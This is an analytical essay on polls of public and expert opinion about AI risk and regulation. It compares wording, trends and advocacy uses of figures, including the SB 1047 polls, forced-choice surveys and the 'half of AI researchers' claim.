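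CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but that Americans want to slow development rather than stop it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave the highest number, with 73% concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

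The best documented of these polls comes from the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that the center interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability sample and found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly. The stated margin of error, 2.9 points, is what a simple random sample of about 1,140 would give, so the pollsters appear to have accounted for the weighting.

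| Poll | Date | What the question measured | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | Likelihood that AI will destroy humanity | 53% likely |
| Politico/Public First | Published by 16 September 2026 | Size of the risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| CBS News | Published 18 September 2026 | Preferred pace of development | Slow it, don't stop it |
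| Labow (AP-NORC) | 24–28 September 2026 | Current pace of development | 64% too fast |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026 | Concern that AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

YouGov's 44% from 2023 and the 53%, 63% and 73% in this table can't be read as a steady rise of about ten points at a time, because the questions measure different things. The last two figures were also published only two weeks apart. A person who gives AI a 5% chance of destroying humanity could consistently call that outcome unlikely, rate the risk as moderate, and be very concerned about it. That person would be counted in the 63% and the 73% but not in the 53%. The two YouGov likelihood figures are the most comparable, although the 2023 question was one item in a list of nine threats.

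### What repeated questions show

Measuring a trend requires asking the same question of the same kind of sample at different times, and YouGov has done this in a few short series. Its two polls in April 2023 both found 46% of respondents concerned about AI ending the human race, although YouGov had rearranged the second questionnaire to avoid alarming people before they reached the question. Contrary to the headlines that spring, the share calling AI that generates text good for society rose from 13% in January to 19% in May, while the share calling it bad stayed about the same, at 36% and 34%. By September 2026 the direction had changed, judging by the title of YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

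Quinnipiac has asked three times whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. The share expecting more harm rose 11 points to 55% between April 2025 and March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September it was 53%, so it had barely changed in six months, although the September poll had the most alarming headline of the autumn. On education, the share expecting more harm rose from 54% to 64% between April 2025 and March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

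Rethink Priorities has the longest series of polls on worry about AI. In April 2023 it estimated that 72% of adults worried about AI only a little or not at all in their daily lives. That share had fallen to 56% by February to April 2025, when it ran the second wave of Pulse, its tracking survey of about 5,600 adults. A randomly chosen adult from 2025 had a 59% chance of being more worried than one from 2023, counting ties as half, and 50% would mean no change. The increase is therefore real but modest, and nearly all of it came before the first Pulse wave in mid-2024.

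Gallup (2026) reports instead that attitudes towards AI improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults. Both series can be right, because people can worry more about a technology while finding more uses for it.

Differences between the parties have changed more clearly than overall opinion. In 2018, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to support developing AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found Democrats still more favorable in late 2024, when 56% of them and 45% of Republicans trusted AI to act in the public interest. By September 2026, YouGov found that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, against 29% of Republicans. The polls asked different questions, but a quirk of wording usually affects both parties, so it is unlikely to explain the reversal.

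### Pew, AIMS, Britain and the Netherlands

Pew's series is the most dependable for the United States, because it uses a large probability sample and keeps the same wording. The share of people who said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023 and 50% in June 2025. Most of the change happened in the year after ChatGPT appeared. In April 2025 Pew also compared 5,410 adults with 1,013 AI experts, whom it found mainly through conference programmes. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. More than half of each group worried that the government would do too little to regulate AI. Pew warns that the expert figures describe only the experts who answered.

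The Sentience Institute's survey on AI, morality and sentience (AIMS) covers topics that other pollsters mostly ignore. In 2023, about one in five US adults believed that some AI systems were already sentient, meaning able to have feelings. While 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, 69% supported a ban on developing it and 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* finds clear evidence of public support for slowing AI down. Support for bans is harder to interpret, because only 24% of Americans in Public First's March 2023 poll thought a ban on new AI research was a good idea. People seem more willing to ban a frightening product than the research that might lead to it.

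British researchers have concentrated on particular uses of AI. Two research institutes, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, surveyed about 4,000 adults in late 2022 and about 3,500 in late 2024 on applications such as cancer detection and facial recognition. People's views depended heavily on the application. The share who said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62% to 72%. The British government also tracks attitudes to data and AI, and supplements its online sample with telephone interviews of people who rarely use digital technology. These interviews partly fill the gap that Elsey and Moss acknowledged in their American sample. Neither programme provides much information about attitudes to extinction risk.

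In the media tests by Otto Barten's Existential Risk Observatory, participants named the most likely causes of human extinction, read an article or watched a video about AI risk, and then answered again. The researchers counted how many people named AI only the second time. The open question is a good choice because it doesn't suggest AI as an answer. But participants answered the second time right after the article or video, when they could guess what the study was about. The results show that coverage can make people think of AI for a few minutes, but they are weak evidence of lasting awareness. The Observatory also has an interest in finding that such coverage works.

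### Concern and salience

Polls can measure both concern about AI, which people express when asked about it, and its salience, or how much it matters to them compared with other issues. In 2023, concern was much higher than salience. Nearly half of Americans told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race, while fewer than 1% named AI as the country's most important problem in Gallup's polling, according to AI Impacts. Elsey and Moss found a similar gap in a single survey, where 70% favoured a federal regulator for AI but only about 8% worried about AI a lot or more.

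Salience has probably risen since then. Pulse shows a modest increase in everyday worry, and Rutgers found that the share of Americans who feel angry about AI grew from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Anger is arguably a better sign of salience than concern is, since people seldom get angry about things they don't think about. But neither question makes people weigh AI against prices, health care or immigration, as they do when they vote.

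The same limit applies to the large majorities for government action in 2026. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development, but most of those people wanted slower development anyway, so they gave up nothing by accepting that condition. AP-NORC's poll, taken weeks before the midterm elections, suggests why strong concern might not have changed many votes. When asked which party would handle AI better, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither could do a good job.

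## How poll results are used in policy debate

Daniel Colson launched the AI Policy Institute in August 2023 with a YouGov poll of 1,001 voters. In *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, the institute openly said it would use polls to establish itself as an expert on AI safety, build relationships with lawmakers and put pressure on them to act. Because its core mission was to demonstrate that the public has valid concerns about AI and wants regulation, the wording of its questions deserves close scrutiny.

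### Slowing AI down: 72% or 82%

Some sources say 72% of the voters in the launch poll wanted to slow AI down, and others say 82%. The figures come from two different questions, and AI Impacts lists the wording of both. In one, after reading brief arguments, 82% chose "We should go slowly and deliberately" and 8% chose speeding up. In the other, 72% said we should slow down the development and deployment of AI, and 12% wanted to speed them up. The launch release compares the 72% with the 8%, so it seems to have combined results from the two questions.

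The 82% who agreed to "go slowly and deliberately" may include people who are content with the current pace, so the figure doesn't measure support for slowing down. Support was lower for stronger measures in the same YouGov survey. 62% agreed that it would be good if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed", and 49% supported a legally enforced pause on advanced research, while 25% opposed it.

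These differences disappeared as the figures spread. Humanist Perspectives' *AI's Moment is Here. Let's Get it Right* (2023) quotes the institute as finding that 82% "prefer slowing down" AI. The advocacy group Public Citizen still used the 72% in its *AI Polling Memo 4.2026* (2026). It gave the correct date, but a figure from the summer of 2023 is weak evidence about voters in 2026.

### Six polls on one California bill

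In 2024 California's legislature debated Senate Bill 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have required developers who spent more than $100 million on training an AI model to write plans for preventing mass damage or casualties. The state attorney general could have sued a developer that ignored its own plan or fell short of industry best practice if its model caused harm or imminently threatened public safety.

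At least six statewide polls asked about the bill that year. Garrison Lovely reported in The American Prospect that the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored the bill, found 77% support in May. Colson's institute found 59% in July, 65% in early August and 70% later that month. A poll commissioned by the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% support (Rosenblatt, 2024, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*). In September Colson ran another poll with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who opposed the bill. They agreed on the questions and published the results in the AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

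The July wording comes from the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), a copy of the questionnaire and results.

| Poll | What respondents read about the bill | Case for | Case against | Support | Oppose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colson's institute, July | Developers must run safety tests and are liable for catastrophic harm if they failed to take precautions | Future models could aid cyberattacks and biological weapons | Supporters are fear mongering; red tape will drive companies away and hit small and open-source developers hardest | 59% | 20% |
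| Chamber of Commerce, August | A new agency would determine how AI models can be developed; small startups could pay tens of millions in fines for not following "orders from state bureaucrats" | None | Companies may leave, taking investment and jobs with them | 28% | 46% |
| Colson and Ball, September | Developers must adopt safety protocols, conduct audits and certify compliance; a new state board regulates them and the attorney general can sue | Future models could aid cyberattacks and biological weapons | The bill could concentrate power in the AI industry and harm open-source AI | 62% | 25% |

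Wiener called the Chamber's wording the "most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen". A push poll is meant to sway people under the guise of asking their opinion. The Chamber replied that its question came directly from the bill's language and pointed to the passages on penalties. But few small startups spend $100 million on training a model, so the question gave a misleading picture of who would pay the fines. Just before the question, respondents had also read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years.

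Critics had also complained about the institute's polls. The September release says the joint poll followed such criticism but does not describe the criticism. One fair objection to the July question is that its opening description of the bill left out the new regulator, which the Chamber had put first. When the same survey asked about eight parts of the bill one by one, the regulator got the least support, with 53% in favour, 13% against and 34% unsure.

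The joint poll is the best evidence of the three, because an opponent of the bill helped write it and it mentions both the regulator and the possibility of lawsuits. Its result is close to the July poll's. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, written by a supporter of the bill, describes the poll as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design a test together. Other pollsters could easily copy the method.

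Most Californians probably had no firm opinion of the bill before a pollster described it to them. In July, 59% supported it and 22% were unsure, but when asked whether their representatives should vote for it, only 47% said yes and 38% were unsure. The majorities in these polls liked a short description of the bill, but they may not have been following the debate and might not remember how their representative voted.

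The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. He then set up a working group of experts to advise on rules for advanced models, according to the California State Senate. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was meant to turn the companies' voluntary safety commitments into legal requirements.

### What forced choices reveal

In June 2026 Colson's AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels. Its *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) relies mainly on forced-choice questions, which make respondents pick between two stated positions, although here they could also say they weren't sure.

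| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary government review | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| No local data centres, or data centres with no AI-specific rules | 57% | 21% | 22% |
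| No local data centres, or data centres with guardrails | 38% | 47% | 15% |
| Local data centres with guardrails or with no AI-specific rules | 73% | 6% | 21% |

When a pollster asks about proposals one at a time, people can approve of all of them. A forced choice between two proposals shows which one they prefer. In this survey, voters as a group preferred standards to a ban and a ban to no regulation. Standards were preferred to one alternative by 78% of voters and to the other by 66%, so the share who preferred standards to both must be between 44%, the smallest possible overlap of those two groups, and 66%.

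Many of the 63% who chose a ban did so only because the alternative was no regulation, so the result doesn't show that 63% of voters want a ban. The institute sensibly interprets it as a rejection of no regulation more than a call for prohibition. In a January 2025 poll that the institute ran for Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*, only 48% chose a ban, compared with 18% for no regulation. The increase in support for a ban may be partly due to wording, since the 2026 ban would last only until research proved more powerful systems safe.

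Whoever writes a forced-choice question decides which positions respondents can choose. "No regulation" here meant leaving all responsibility for illegal activity with users, and 8% chose it over mandatory standards. When the alternative was voluntary review or company-led standards, 22% to 24% chose the lighter approach. Some of the strongest objections to SB 1047 weren't among the options. In the joint poll, opponents had argued that laws should deal with current harms and that long-term risks were a matter for the national government. In 2026, a voter who agreed with them would have had to pick the nearest option or say "not sure".

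In the data centre questions, the ban was worded the same way in both pairings, but support for it fell by 19 points when the alternative included guardrails. These covered job protections, such as worker retraining, as well as safety, so the results don't show which part changed people's answers. Depending on the pairing cited, an advocate could truthfully report that 57% would ban local data centres or that more people would accept one than refuse it.

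The institute overstates support when it writes that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans accept a local data centre with guardrails. Only 47% of all voters chose that option when they could refuse the data centre. The party figures must come from the last pairing, where both options allowed it to be built. The institute also overstates Republican support in a chart heading, which puts every oversight measure tested above 65%, although the report elsewhere gives 61% for government-led standards.

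The survey's most quotable result, that 86% want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, came from asking respondents to agree or disagree with a statement rather than from a forced choice. The statement mentioned no drawbacks and no mechanism, much like Zhang and Dafoe's statement about careful management. The institute also points out that YouGov got similar results when it repeated some of the institute's questions in 2023. This is some reassurance about the institute's panels, but YouGov used identical wording, so the comparison can't reveal a problem with the questions.

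The survey reached local radio within weeks. WKIP's *Bipartisan Support For Tighter AI Regulation* (2026) says that 68% of Americans support a formal review process for advanced models. The figure comes from likely voters who were asked to choose between a review like the one for new drugs and a light-touch approach. When the institute asked only whether they supported a formal review, 65% said yes. The difference is small here, but listeners could not have known that the 68% came from a choice between two options.

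### Should federal law override state AI laws?

Advocates have used polls heavily in the dispute over whether Congress should stop states from making their own AI laws. In May 2025 the House narrowly passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI laws. A week later, with the bill before the Senate, Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reported that Americans in both parties opposed the ban, and called for its removal from the bill.

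Colson's institute entered the dispute with its June 2026 survey, which found that 16% of voters would bar states from regulating AI, 50% would let states act until Congress passes a law, and 20% would let states set their own rules indefinitely. The institute adds the last two figures together and reports that 70% want states to keep some authority. An opponent could instead add the first two and report that 66% accept that state rules should end, either now or once Congress has acted. The survey is good evidence that voters oppose blocking state rules while there is no federal law, but it gives little indication of what they would think of a federal law that replaced them with strong rules of its own.

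Other groups have aimed polls at individual politicians. In June 2026, Tech Oversight Project published *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws*, with separate results from the districts of Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The two had proposed a bill to block state laws on the development of AI models. A member of Congress may take a poll of their own district more seriously than a national one, but Tech Oversight Project's description of the bill needs the same checking as the Chamber's description of SB 1047.

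### "Half of AI researchers"

People also repeat figures from expert surveys without their qualifications. In 2023 commentators often said that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. The claim comes from the 2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Grace's team invited 4,271 people, and 738 responded. Only 149 of them answered the version of the extinction question that didn't mention losing control of AI. Critics objected that a claim about a whole profession rested on these answers, which came from about 3.5% of the people invited.

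AI Impacts replies that other respondents got near-identical versions of the question. This answers much of the objection, because the survey assigned the versions at random, so there is no reason to expect the 149 people in this group to be more worried than the other respondents. For a group of that size, a share near one half has a margin of error of about eight points. The low response rate remains a separate problem.

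In the much larger 2023 round, the share was again close to half on some questions. The claim is therefore roughly right about the people who answered, but it leaves out the non-respondents and the disempowerment part of the question. It would be more accurate to say that about half of the researchers who responded saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power.

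### Do polls change decisions?

It is much harder to show that a poll changed a decision than to show that people quoted it. A lawmaker who cites a poll in a speech may have chosen the position first and found the poll afterwards.

Hatz, Dreksler, Wei and Zhang surveyed 524 local US officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023 for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025). Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%, far more than chance would explain. The study did not measure why support rose. Public opinion polls are only one of many possible causes, since ChatGPT's release and the open letters on AI risk had put the subject in the news by 2023. Testing whether polls influence officials would require showing poll results to a randomly chosen half of a group of officials and comparing their later votes with those of the other half.

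Advocates gave politicians polls throughout 2026. The AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that 81% of voters preferred guardrails to no regulation, both in ten toss-up House districts and in eight states, most of which had competitive Senate races. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, the institute's sister advocacy organisation, used the results to call for legislation. The House poll had 2,830 respondents, or about 283 per district, so it gave only a rough estimate of opinion in each district. In July, *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on a survey that found support for a federal AI agency. Days before the midterm elections, *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (Stanciuc, 2026) covered another poll on AI safety. This coverage shows that the polls reached the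 political press, but not that they changed any votes in Congress.

The history of SB 1047 gives little sign that polls decided the outcome. An early version of the bill passed the state Senate 32 to 1. In early August 2024, the AI Policy Institute's *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes* reported that voters didn't want the bill made less aggressive, but legislators still amended it to meet many of Anthropic's concerns. The Chamber's poll appeared in Politico's California newsletter just before the final votes, but the Assembly still passed the bill, 41 to 9 in the initial count.

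Colson makes a modest claim for his polls. He told Transformer that leaders can decide against what their constituents want, but that it is important for them to know what that is. Newsom could have known what voters wanted on SB 1047, because the AI Policy Institute's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* had publicised the institute's July poll, in which 52% of respondents wanted him to sign the bill and 14% wanted him to veto it.
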